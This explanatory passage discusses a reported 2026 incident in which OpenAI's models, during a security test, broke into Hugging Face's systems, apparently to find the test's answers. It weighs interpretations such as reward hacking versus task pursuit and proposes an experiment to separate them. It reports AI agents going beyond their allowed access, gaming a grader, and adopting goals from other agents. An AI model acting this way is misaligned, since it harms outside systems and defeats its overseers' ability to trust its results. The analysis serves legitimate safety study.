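In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that during a security test its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find the test's answers. In *The Hugging Face Incident*, the blogger Scott Alexander treats this as a textbook case of an AI pursuing success at its task in ways its makers didn't intend. This is a weaker claim than saying that a score had captured the models. Alexander distinguishes several goals that training might instil, including succeeding at the current task, repeating whatever worked before, and gaining abilities that help with tasks in general.

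A later investigation found evidence of more than one motive. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies reward hacking as a main driver, and many of the agents reasoned about how to satisfy the grader. Most already had the required answer but carried on because they wrongly believed the grader also checked how they had reached it. The extra work did not raise their scores. Some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and adopted goals from other agents.

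The agents may have chased marks from an imagined grader because they wanted a high score. But they could equally have wanted to solve the problem as they understood it, or had a trained habit of never giving up, so the behavior doesn't prove capture. One could test this by giving similar agents full marks at the start, making sure they believed it, and seeing whether they stopped looking for answers. If they kept looking, they probably weren't after the score.
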